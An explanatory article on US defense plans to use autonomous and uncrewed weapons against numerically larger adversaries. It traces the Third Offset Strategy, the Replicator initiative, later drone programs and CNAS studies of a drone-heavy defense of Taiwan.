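# US defense planning on using autonomous weapons to offset larger adversary forces

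## The Third Offset Strategy, 2014 to 2018

An offset strategy is a plan to counter an adversary's advantage, usually in numbers, with a different one, usually in technology. The United States pursued two against the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In November 2014 the Department of Defense announced that it wanted a third, against China and Russia, and within a year its leaders had picked artificial intelligence and autonomous machines as the starting point. The Third Offset Strategy was an official label for only about four years, but later American plans for using autonomous weapons against larger forces grew out of the same arguments.

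Its main advocate was Robert Work, a retired Marine artillery officer who served as deputy secretary of defense from May 2014 to July 2017. His argument started with geography. Work (2015), in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*, called America's wars "away games" because US forces have to cross an ocean before they can fight. Two years later he told Eliason (2017), in *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, that an adversary would begin with the advantage in time, space and the initial balance of forces because most US combat power sits at home. Even if its military were stronger overall, the United States would at first lack what the military calls mass, the quantity of combat power (ships, aircraft, missiles, people) that a side can bring to bear.

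### The first two offsets

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, he estimated that NATO would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. Europe was still rebuilding and Washington was trying to balance its budget, so neither would pay for that many. Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons instead, including small battlefield weapons such as the Davy Crockett, which was meant for battalion commanders. The Army also redesigned its divisions to spread out under nuclear attack, but abandoned the design by the early 1960s, partly because it depended on technology that had not yet been fielded. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had matched the American nuclear arsenal, and a threat to answer tanks with nuclear weapons was no longer believable.

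The second offset replaced nuclear explosions with accuracy. A Pentagon research program that began in 1973 recommended conventional weapons "with near-zero miss", which are now called guided or precision weapons. To use them at long range, a military also needs a battle network, which consists of the sensors, communications, command posts and weapons that together find and strike targets. Work's favorite example of a battle network, in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), was British air defense in the Second World War. Radar and spotters with binoculars detected the bombers, underground command centers decided how to respond, and fighters, guns and barrage balloons carried out the response.

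Soviet plans called for successive waves of armor to attack one point in NATO's line until it broke. NATO could remove much of the Soviet advantage in tanks if it found the second wave while it was still far behind the front and hit it with missiles that scattered anti-tank munitions. The Pentagon demonstrated this technique in New Mexico in 1982 under the name Assault Breaker. Two years later, the head of the Soviet General Staff concluded that such weapons could serve the same purpose as tactical nuclear weapons.

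The two earlier offsets are weaker evidence that offsets succeed than Work made them out to be. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's history office, points out that no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested either one. The 1991 Gulf War did test the second offset's weapons, but against a much weaker Iraqi army, and by Work's count only about 8 percent of the weapons dropped in that war were guided. No one in the Eisenhower administration spoke of a "first offset". Work and his colleagues arranged the history into a series afterward because it made their case easier to explain. The Soviet General Staff took guided weapons seriously, which is good evidence that the weapons deterred but weaker evidence that they would have stopped a larger army.

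### Why Work wanted a third

Work believed that by 2014 Russia and China had rough parity with the United States in guided weapons and battle networks. He said at Brookings that the US military had never faced an opponent that could see as far as it could and fire guided weapons as densely. Accuracy had let a small force do the work of a large one, but once both sides shoot accurately, the side with more launchers and missiles near the fight has the advantage again.

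Both countries had also spent heavily on ways to break American networks through cyberattack, jamming and attacks on satellites. Work (2015), in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, treated eastern Ukraine as a preview of such warfare. Ukrainian commanders had told the Pentagon that they came under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of speaking on the radio, and that Russian jamming made their drones fall out of the sky. Defense News reported that Work, in a London speech that September, said new Pentagon research had found large units "simply too vulnerable" to guided weapons. They would have to split into smaller units that could still fight together.

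Sources disagree on how far the Third Offset was meant to counter larger forces. Gentile and colleagues write that, unlike the first two offsets, it aimed to address the particular challenges of fighting China and Russia rather than their quantitative advantage. Work's own statements don't quite fit that account. According to the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript of November 2015, he described an offset as an advantage over adversaries "who might outnumber you". In the Eliason interview, he listed the initial balance of forces first among three things he wanted to offset, ahead of parity in guided weapons and attacks on networks. He also said the strategy would let allies avoid building large forces they could not afford, a plain claim that it could substitute for numbers. Numbers were probably one problem among several, and Work seems to have been thinking mostly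 of being outnumbered locally and early in a conflict.

### The five building blocks

His answer rested on autonomy, which is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or finding a target, without a person steering it. An uncrewed system is one with no person aboard, and it may or may not be autonomous. A small quadcopter that a soldier flies with a handset is uncrewed but has very little autonomy. Crewed ships can also carry autonomous systems. The US Navy's Aegis air-defense system has had an automatic mode since 1986, for when too many missiles arrive too fast for the crew to handle. Autonomy matters to an outnumbered force because each remotely steered machine ties up at least one person, so the number of machines can grow faster than the number of people only if the machines are autonomous.

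The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, had told Work that the competition he had to win was in artificial intelligence and autonomy. Its members believed the technology had reached an inflection point but admitted they could not prove it. He drew five "building blocks" from the board's work and the Pentagon's own studies.

The first was learning machines, for tasks that require reacting faster than people can. His example in the December 2015 speech was Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where each incoming rocket will land and doesn't fire at those heading for empty ground. He also described electronic warfare aircraft, whose crews used to fly home after meeting an unfamiliar radar signal and wait for specialists to devise a countermeasure. Two research programs aimed to let software devise one during the flight. Against a larger opponent, learning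 machines offer faster responses. Iron Dome also saves interceptors by ignoring harmless rockets, so a defender can survive a bigger salvo with the same stock.

Human-machine collaboration meant using computers to help people make decisions. Work often cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and machines. The military example was the F-35 fighter, whose computers combine data from all around the aircraft and display it inside the pilot's helmet. Better and faster decisions should let fewer aircraft accomplish more. The chess story supports only part of this argument, because both players start with sixteen pieces and see the whole board. It shows that good advice can win a contest between equal forces, but not how large a numerical disadvantage it can overcome.

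Assisted human operations covered equipment that makes one person more effective, such as wearable electronics, heads-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. Work compared it to the lane-departure warning in a car. He also mentioned a research program to automate enough of a cockpit that an aircraft could fly with a smaller crew, which of everything on the list would most directly reduce the number of people needed. For the time being, he ruled out "enhanced" operations such as genetically modifying soldiers, though he expected adversaries to try them.

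Human-machine combat teaming paired crewed and uncrewed systems. The Army's Apache helicopter already worked with the Gray Eagle drone, and the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft with the Triton drone. The more ambitious version was a swarm, a group of uncrewed systems that coordinate with one another. Work said one mission commander would direct the whole swarm, instead of several operators controlling each drone. This would help offset a larger force by letting each person direct more machines.

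The last block was autonomous weapons, which Waxman (2014), in *CNAS Report on War in the Robotic Age*, defined as weapons that can identify and engage targets on their own. Work used the term in a more restrained sense. His example was the Small Diameter Bomb, which engineers were modifying to navigate without GPS when an enemy jams the signal. He told the Brookings audience that a person would set the list and the priorities for weapons that choose among targets, much as an American air group commander in 1944 told his pilots to attack carriers first, then battleships, then heavy cruisers. Machines might decide for themselves to fire in defense, where seconds count, but people would make every offensive decision to kill. A force wastes fewer shots if its weapons still work under jamming, and it does not need a person to guide a weapon all the way to its target if the weapon can pick from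 a list.

All five blocks depended on a single network that would itself learn. Work imagined seven missiles fired at a group of warships. One flies high, watches how the ships defend themselves, and reports anything new. A learning machine suggests a response, a commander approves it, and the next seven missiles carry altered software. In his example, the second salvo is more effective than the first although it is no larger.

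### Better networks or more machines

Nearly everything on that list makes an existing force work better. Another idea at the time was that the United States could use robots to make its forces large again, and people often confuse the two. The argument for using robots this way came largely from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that Work led for about a year before he returned to the Pentagon.

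In January 2014, while still chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Robert Work published a report there, *20YY*, with Shawn Brimley, its director of studies. Work and Brimley (2014) predicted that uncrewed and autonomous systems would play the central roles in warfare, for both the United States and its enemies. They cited the spread of guided weapons and the spiraling cost of personnel and crewed combat systems. If each generation of crewed aircraft costs more than the last, a fixed budget buys fewer of them, and uncrewed systems look like a way to keep numbers up. CNAS later called the report the "intellectual foundation" of the Third Offset.

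Paul Scharre, who ran the CNAS program that followed from the report, took the argument further in *The Coming Swarm* that October. He proposed restoring mass to American forces by building large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems. Many small machines can saturate a defense because the enemy has to deal with each one. Losing some of them weakens the group gradually, whereas a force built around a few expensive aircraft loses a large share of its strength with each one shot down. The Pentagon calls such machines attritable, meaning cheap enough that commanders accept losing many of them. The key measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other spends to stop it. In a hypothetical case where a defender fires a $1 million interceptor at a $50,000 drone, the defender spends 20 times as much as the attacker, even if the interceptor hits.

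Cheap drones can help any side that uses them, however. An article in War on the Rocks introducing the CNAS report warned that off-the-shelf drones could already let a single terrorist field a swarm. It added that the robotics revolution would happen whether or not the United States moved first.

The two ideas overlap, since a swarm needs a network and Work praised swarms, but they require different purchases. Better networks require software, secure communications, common data standards and a modest number of capable machines. Mass requires factories, low unit prices and very large orders, and the Pentagon did not seriously attempt it until the Replicator initiative of 2023. As deputy secretary, Work put the network first. He worried about cost-exchange ratios, and in London he asked for cheaper ways to stop missile salvos, such as lasers and high-speed projectiles fired from guns. But when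 a reporter at Brookings asked him about force size, with the incoming Trump administration proposing a 350-ship navy, he said he would first harden existing equipment against cyberattack, fill capability gaps and buy more munitions. He would build up the force only after that, and after a debate about America's role in the world.

### Criticism at the time

Much of the Pentagon expected the Third Offset to pass. Officials had lived through two earlier campaigns for high-technology warfare, the "Revolution in Military Affairs" and "Transformation", and some planned to wait this one out. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, warned at Work's January 2015 speech that the term could come to "mean all things to all people". Work came close to conceding her point when he replied that Europe, Asia and the Middle East each needed a different offset and that the effort was a continual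 review of where the United States could gain an edge. He came close again that November, when he answered the complaint that the strategy had no specific threat in view. He said it was for deterring Russia and China but would also help with terrorism, including by analyzing the Islamic State's social media posts.

The military services had a more practical objection. They feared that money for new technology would come from cuts to brigades, squadrons and ships, further shrinking the force whose small size the strategy was meant to offset. Work and his allies thought the services were too attached to size. Jim McCarthy, a Navy officer who took part, told the RAND researchers that the Navy accepted the argument for modernization but still had to maintain a fleet and carry out missions, and could free up money only by giving something up. Work never really had an answer to this beyond balancing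 force size against modernization. He told the Reagan forum that he wanted few cuts to the force and, in exchange, accepted the risk of buying new capabilities more slowly than he would like.

Others doubted that the network would survive contact with an enemy. Work acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" about this inside his own department. He said that good design combined with defenses that learn could protect the network, but this was a hope that he had no test to support. He was more persuasive in answering the charge that he was putting technology ahead of people. He argued that every major army in the 1930s could get radios, tanks and aircraft, and that Germany gained its early advantage by combining them in a new way of fighting. The comparison also shows that an offset's advantage is limited when rivals can get the same technologies. Work expected rivals to follow quickly because commercial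 firms were developing the key technologies and would sell them widely, so he did not promise an advantage that would last for decades, as the second offset's had.

### What had changed by 2018

Work told Eliason that the department had put about $25 billion into Third Offset demonstrations and new capabilities over fiscal years 2016 to 2018, or about 1.4 percent of its total budget over those years, which was roughly $600 billion a year. Most of the money went to experiments, and Work said at Brookings that the budget included nothing to sustain the results. He and Defense Secretary Ashton Carter had planned it that way so that the next administration could choose which results to buy.

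Institutions changed more. The budget of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for old weapons, grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016. The office adapted the Navy's SM-6 air-defense missile to sink ships as well, and worked on small swarming drones. The Defense Innovation Unit opened in Silicon Valley to buy commercial technology quickly, and became permanent in 2018. One of its early successes was a $1.5 million contract for small drones that enter a building ahead of Navy SEALs and map the rooms. Project Maven, which Work set up in April 2017, used artificial intelligence to sort through drone video. Google worked on the project but became reluctant to continue after its employees protested.

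None of this gave the United States a force that could make up for smaller numbers. Gentile and colleagues, who finished their research in late 2020, found that the Third Offset had not produced capabilities to offset China's and Russia's, and thought it far from clear that the technologies then in development ever would. They did judge it a success in changing the Pentagon's thinking. The 2018 National Defense Strategy named China and Russia as strategic competitors and listed autonomy and artificial intelligence among its priorities, positions that had been almost unacceptable in the Pentagon four years earlier. The study relies heavily on interviews with people who ran the effort, which makes its praise somewhat less credible and its finding about capabilities more credible.

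The Pentagon dropped the label for ordinary reasons. James Mattis, who became defense secretary in January 2017, regarded the Third Offset as a method for finding new capabilities rather than a strategy. Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive who replaced Work that July, chaired its steering panel only once, and the panel last met in the summer of 2018. By then the new defense strategy had absorbed the Third Offset's main ideas, and a separate campaign seemed unnecessary. Work later thought a blander name would have made fewer enemies. General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who had worked alongside him, was less sure that the ideas were safe. They were written into little besides a strategy document, which the next defense secretary would replace.

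## Replicator and the programs that followed it

The Third Offset label disappeared, but within five years the idea of using autonomous machines against a larger force returned, this time with an emphasis on numbers. On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, who then held Work's old job as deputy secretary of defense, told an industry conference that China's biggest military advantage was mass, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon to produce thousands of autonomous weapon systems to counter China* (2023). Her answer was an initiative called Replicator. *DOD's Replicator Program* (Greenwalt, 2023) quotes her as saying that within 18 to 24 months the Pentagon would "field attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains", such as air, land and sea.

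General David Berger, who led the Marine Corps until 2023, said at the event recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that China could build ships and aircraft faster than the United States, and that American technology was no longer far enough ahead to compensate. He called autonomy "a way to make yourself bigger than you are" because it let the same number of people cover a larger area.

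According to the Congressional Research Service briefing *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to spread combat power over many inexpensive machines, make its force harder for the enemy to find and destroy, and impose an unfavorable cost-exchange ratio on the enemy. Scharre had made much the same case in 2014.

Officials added that Replicator would supplement exquisite systems, the Pentagon's term for highly capable, expensive weapons bought in small numbers, such as submarines and stealth aircraft. In *Move Fast and Scale*, a history of the initiative, Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman (2026) recall a congressman's fear that drones would take money from long-range anti-ship missiles. Hicks told reporters at the time that the drones complemented such missiles rather than replaced them. The official claim was therefore more modest than the announcement suggested.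 Replicator would help against the mass of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), but only alongside existing US forces.

### No new office and little new money

Replicator was also meant to show that the Pentagon could move weapons from prototype to mass production quickly. Many American prototypes never cross that gap, which Pentagon officials call a "valley of death". Hicks wanted to start with one kind of weapon and then do the same with others. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) accordingly called Replicator a process, with attritable drones as its first use.

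Hicks ran Replicator without creating a new office or weapons program. The military services nominated projects they already had and kept control of the contracts. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Silicon Valley office from Work's time, coordinated the projects, and Hicks called it the "engine room". She and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, chaired a quarterly meeting to oversee the work, and the unit's director chaired a monthly one to clear obstacles.

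Replicator's staff saved time mostly by putting everyone who had to confirm the need for a weapon on one secure call. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and a military service each confirm the need in turn, passing a memo from one office to the next. Identifying needs and choosing weapons this way can take one to two years. Hicks approved Replicator's first group of weapons in December 2023, less than four months after her speech, and troops began receiving them the following spring.

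The planners expected to spend about $500 million a year for two years, a small fraction of what Work's department had put into the Third Offset. Even this was hard to get, because Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million out of existing accounts. Congress responded by writing "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator into the 2024 budget. According to Hicks and Sherman, this figure was deliberately set below the true total. The second year's $500 million seems to have come only in July 2025, through a separate spending law passed a month before the deadline.

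### The drones and their software

The Pentagon kept most of the list secret, partly to keep China from studying the weapons. It has confirmed four aircraft. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius-600 are loitering munitions, which circle until they have a target and then dive into it. Anduril's Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100 are small reconnaissance drones. The Pentagon has also acknowledged buying uncrewed boats, without naming them. The press has reported that the list includes Anduril's Dive-LD, an underwater vehicle.

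Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* puts the price of a Switchblade 600 at well over $100,000 and reports that Ukraine buys drones for the same purpose for as little as $300. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Switchblade flies much farther and carries a larger warhead. But even at $100,000 each, Replicator's entire $1 billion would have bought only 10,000, and the Congressional Research Service cites estimates that Ukraine was using up to 10,000 cheap drones a month. A $100,000 weapon can still produce a good cost-exchange ratio against a warship or an expensive interceptor, but it is much harder to buy in quantities that would change the balance of numbers.

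The Pentagon gave separate contracts to seven companies for software to control the drones and let them work together. Aditi Kumar, then second in command at the Defense Innovation Unit, said at Brookings that thousands of pieces of hardware would be "not that helpful" to a commander who had to direct them all. Work had hoped to solve the same problem by having one person command a whole swarm. In the second round of selections, Hicks made the services pay for any new drones but kept central funding for the software.

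That software was also the least mature part. Responsible Statecraft describes a test off California in the summer of 2025 in which a software fault caused two autonomous boats to collide. The Defense Innovation Unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which was also supplying software for Replicator. Kumar responded that boats get blown up in testing and that this is what taking risks looks like. That is a fair defense of a research program, but a weaker one for Replicator, which had promised thousands of working weapons by August 2025.

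### The August 2025 deadline

In August 2024 Hicks said that Replicator was on track to meet its goal by the end of August 2025, according to the Pentagon. She repeated this in January 2025, days before leaving office. Officials in the next administration were less specific about the program's progress. Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, told Congress in June that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands of systems.

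The best public evidence comes from T.S. Allen, who directed this part of Replicator until about June 2025. He said at Brookings that by the time he left, his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract, which were still being built. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reported that several current and former officials had also suggested a figure in the hundreds. The Pentagon declined to give a number. The Congressional Research Service and Responsible Statecraft also say "hundreds", but the Congressional Research Service relies on the Brookings event and Responsible Statecraft relies on the Congressional Research Service, so neither is independent evidence. Nobody has published a count as of the deadline. Replicator very probably missed its target, but may have reached it since.

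Allen was content with this. He described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took over his unit, received Switchblades and reconnaissance drones through Replicator, and found them among his most lethal weapons in exercises. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thought land forces probably needed ten times what Replicator had delivered. He expected Replicator's most important effect to be at sea, where the Navy was on course to have probably the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s.

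The brigade had been showing its drones to Hegseth in Poland, so the episode is weak evidence about China. The Congressional Research Service questions whether the chosen systems have enough range to contribute in the Pacific and can operate in its weather. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation into questions like these in July 2024.

### Why it fell short

In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal investigated the delays. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary of the findings, some systems were unreliable, and others cost too much or took too long to build for the Pentagon to buy enough of them. Officials had selected some systems that were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones, and to connect them to its existing command systems. The Washington Times (2025) also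 reported turf wars inside the Pentagon and resentment among established contractors who thought the Defense Innovation Unit favored Silicon Valley.

Hicks and Sherman reply that Replicator was on track when they left, and that they don't know what happened afterward or whether it met its goal. They point to the collapse of the normal budget process, and note that wind and wildfires in California had disrupted production at AeroVironment. Kumar's account overlaps with the Journal's more than it conflicts with it. She said the team deliberately backed some untested systems, knowing they might not succeed within two years, to bring new companies into the business. The Journal treated as poor vetting what was at least partly a choice, although an odd one for an initiative with a public deadline.

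Greenwalt warned Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's purchasing system could not work at the speed Replicator required, except in rare cases and outside the normal budget rules. Hicks had chosen to work within those rules because Senate appropriators insisted on it and because she believed that reforms imposed from outside the services do not last. Replicator bought faster than usual, but not as fast as it needed to.

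Hicks and Sherman draw five lessons about managing reform: set ambitious but realistic goals, give people reasons to support the change, lead from the top, stay involved during execution, and communicate well. On communication, they admit that disclosing the cost earlier would have prevented some criticism. The lessons are sensible, but they concern whether the Pentagon can buy cheap drones quickly, not whether the drones would offset a larger force.

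Their better evidence of success is the July 2025 spending law, which they estimate included $4 billion to $8 billion for the kinds of weapons Replicator had promoted. They also treat Chinese state television's coverage, including a broadcast that showed a hologram of Hicks beside a newscaster, as a sign that the announcement had an effect. But other Chinese commentary called the plan "a fantasy", so Beijing seems to have been paying attention without necessarily being deterred.

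### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

In September 2024 the Pentagon chose defense against small drones as the task for Replicator 2. A year later Hegseth moved that work to a new counter-drone task force, which made its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026. The original drone effort went to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command. Accounts differ on whether Replicator survived the move. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion piece, says the Pentagon dissolved Replicator. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said in December 2025 that it was "very much alive" and that his forces were exercising with it.

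The new group had $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the White House requested $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times as much and more than 50 times Replicator's planned total cost. Only about $1 billion of the request was in the regular defense budget. The rest depended on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can approve by simple majority.

Reconciliation money was a weak foundation. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported in June that Senate appropriators doubted there would be another reconciliation bill for defense. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to paying for core priorities with one-time money, because companies will not build factories without steady orders. It noted that the Pentagon had committed only half the funds almost a year after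 the 2025 reconciliation law passed. The committee supported more spending on drones and recommended increasing the regular budget for them and several other priorities.

Defense One doubts that the group could spend that much in a year, since it lacks the contracting officers, lawyers and program managers to do so. Reconciliation funds would ease this problem because they can be spent over up to five years. Defense One also describes a shift from buying particular drones toward buying software that can run on any cheap airframe. An early example is the decision to put Shield AI's Hivemind, which pilots aircraft autonomously, into LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone. The shift addresses the part of Replicator that went worst, although buying the software is easier than showing that it can coordinate thousands of machines in combat.

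In July 2026 the Pentagon also abandoned Hicks's decision to leave the services in charge. It put all uncrewed and autonomous systems under one manager who reports to the deputy secretary, according to Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) describes the change as part of a push to field weapons faster. Hicks and Sherman argue from earlier cases that centralizing such an effort can deliver equipment quickly but changes little in the services, which have to operate the equipment and keep paying for it.

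### The Drone Dominance Program

The largest confirmed orders are for much simpler weapons. The Drone Dominance Program, which began in 2025, mainly buys small one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit their targets. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 by 2027. It chooses suppliers through contests called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the competing drones.

*Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the first contest, at Fort Benning in Georgia, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. After the second, at Fort Carson in Colorado, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more. Together, the two rounds would cover a little under half of the goal. Deliveries may lag well behind these orders and plans, as Replicator's did.

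The drones improved between contests. In the first, only 24 percent flew 10 kilometers. The second involved 1,858 flights by 23 models from 19 companies, and all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers. Perennial Autonomy won the deep-strike category, and Neros won the close-combat category. Officials said the new drones were cheaper than the first batch and relied less on foreign parts. Another contest, for drones that drop bombs, was due in October, and two more full Gauntlets are to follow about six months apart.

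Drones in these quantities would give the United States mass, but it is less clear that they would give it autonomy. People flew the drones in the contests, and Harper reports results on range and performance in two kinds of mission, not on how many drones one person can direct. A range of 15 kilometers is also more useful to infantry in a land war than to forces that must cover the distances of the western Pacific. The program may help the Army a great deal but do fairly little about China's advantage in ships and missiles.

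### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star commander. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it would have "service-like authorities", meaning it could do some things that normally only the Army, Navy and other services do, such as buying equipment. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. He wanted the people who fight with drones to work directly with those who design them, and said the services would create new career paths for autonomous warfare.

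He named the team preparing the command Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which an outnumbered English army defeated the French, though Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. He said the English won because they had a new technology, the longbow, while the French relied on "legacy armor", and that cheap, mass-produced drones would defeat expensive modern weapons in the same way.

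The analogy has other problems. The longbow was not new, as English archers had already beaten a French army with it at Crécy in 1346. It was cheap, but archers took years to train, so the English depended on a large supply of skilled people, which autonomy is supposed to make unnecessary. The French also had nothing comparable in such numbers, whereas China does. Hicks and Sherman write that one Chinese company, DJI, had nearly cornered the commercial market for small drones, and that American manufacturers had to work around a supply chain China dominated. Agincourt shows that cheap weapons can beat expensive ones when the ground and the tactics suit them, but it is much less useful as a guide to fighting an enemy that can also make more of the cheap weapons.

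The command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo from the project's leaders, Owen West, a former energy trader on leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. They plan to discuss the new powers with Congress by the end of December, send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, and have the command ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027. Creating such a command requires legislation, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The approved mission includes building uncrewed forces that can keep fighting "while winning the cost exchange". Replicator had the same goal, which no American drone program has yet tested against an opponent like China.

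## The plan to defend Taiwan with large numbers of drones

American planners most often test these ideas against the scenario of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China has the world's largest navy and an air force much larger than Taiwan's, but its troops would have to cross about 170 kilometers of water and land under fire on a small number of suitable beaches. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a CNAS study, cites an estimate that the Chinese navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the roughly 156,000 that the Allies landed on the first day in Normandy. Chinese ships would have to make many crossings, so disabling a ship on the first crossing would also remove it from all the later ones.

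Drones were part of this planning by 2020. The War Zone's *Massive drone swarm over strait decisive in Taiwan conflict wargames* describes an Air Force wargame from that year that included a hypothetical swarm of small drones. A RAND report, also from 2020, concluded that hundreds of cheap, networked drones could guide American long-range missiles to the invasion fleet. Drones in that role are mainly scouts, which is closer to Work's idea of a better network than to relying on numbers.

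### Buying time

In June 2024 Admiral Paparo told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes him as saying he would use classified weapons to make the invaders "utterly miserable for a month", which would give him time for "the rest of everything". Hellscape was therefore a plan for the opening of a war. It addressed the problem Work had described in 2015, that American forces start far away and outnumbered. It assumed that ships, submarines and aircraft would arrive later and do most of the fighting.

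Paparo gave no quantities, so outsiders can judge only the idea. To last a month with single-use weapons, the United States would need large stocks near the strait, or a way to bring in more under fire.

Defense Priorities' *Target Taiwan* (2025) casts doubt on the second half of the plan. Guam is more than 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan and Hawaii more than 8,000, and the think tank expects China's first missile, drone and air attacks to disable allied airbases in the region. American ground troops would then arrive too late to fight the first landing. If so, extra time would be even more valuable, but American drones that need those bases would be harder to launch.

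### The problem of distance

Ten days after Paparo's remarks appeared, CNAS published *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), the most detailed public study of the question. For the study, Stacie Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell compiled a dataset of military drone transfers since 1995 and examined the recent wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They also ran a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scenario and choose moves, meant to produce new ways of using drones in a war over Taiwan.

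Such an exercise can show which weapons reach the fight, what the players wish they had, and where a plan depends on something nobody has arranged. It can't show how many drones would get past Chinese defenses, because the designers set those odds. A single run also can't show how often a plan would work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, played its wargame of a Chinese blockade 26 times and varied how far China escalated, according to its *Report Launch*. Repetition shows how much the result depends on the players' choices, but every run shares the designers' assumptions.

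The main finding of the CNAS exercise was that geography puts the United States at a significant disadvantage, because it needs drones with long range and endurance, which usually cost more (CNAS, 2024). Chinese forces have to cross only about 175 kilometers and can fly from hardened bases at home. A drone from Guam has to fly about 2,700 kilometers each way, and one from northern Luzon in the Philippines about 640.

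This weakens the economic argument for the US fielding large numbers of drones. Longer range requires more fuel and a larger airframe, so the same budget buys fewer drones. A drone that flies only five kilometers is useful to a Taiwanese soldier on the beach but not to an American on Guam. Breaking Defense's *US needs to invest in cheaper long-range drones for Taiwan scenario* (2024) quotes Pettyjohn on the Switchblade 600, then the only weapon the Pentagon had acknowledged buying through Replicator. She thought the short-range weapon would suit Taiwan well but saw little role for it with US troops.

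The study still found important uses for American drones, which could find ships, pass targets to missiles and attack the fleet directly. Pettyjohn argued at a panel that attack drones could choose which ships to hit without remote instructions, because ships have distinctive signatures. Work, by then back at CNAS, suggested a "fence" of underwater drones to warn that an invasion had begun and drone boats to attack Chinese ships in port, according to The Maritime Executive's *Study: The Right Unmanned Systems Could Help Defeat an Invasion of Taiwan*.

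For the United States, CNAS recommended many "good enough" long-range drones for scouting and attack, and fewer stealthy ones to watch heavily defended areas. It also called for autonomous attack drones cheap enough to use in numbers that would overwhelm ships' defenses, and more sophisticated drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. For Taiwan, it recommended large numbers of short- and medium-range drones that need no runway, along with drone boats and underwater drones. It also recommended giving Taiwanese ground troops first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera.

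One way around the distance is to put American drones on Taiwan before a war. The study recommended considering this, since delivering them later would tie up scarce transports on very dangerous trips, but warned that the move would be politically sensitive. Stimson Center's *Strategic Sufficiency* (2025) argues for small drones even without such a move, saying that American troops in the Pacific urgently need ones that one person or a small team can carry. That is reasonable for troops already on islands in the region, but their drones would protect those islands far more than Taiwan's beaches. Another option is long-range underwater drones. The Atlantic Council held a two-day wargame on them in November 2025, and thought they would be particularly useful to US forces if they could travel over 1,000 kilometers.

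### What Ukraine suggests

Much of the enthusiasm for Hellscape comes from the war in Ukraine, where a smaller army has used cheap drones to hold off a larger one. *Evolution Not Revolution*, Pettyjohn's companion study of that war from February 2024, concluded that drones had changed the battlefield without revolutionizing warfare. Their effects were local, people still piloted most of them, and they worked best with other weapons, for instance by finding targets for artillery. Ukraine kept inventing new uses for drones, but Russia adapted and then outproduced it. CNAS called this a "cautionary tale" for the United States, which was betting that it could out-innovate China.

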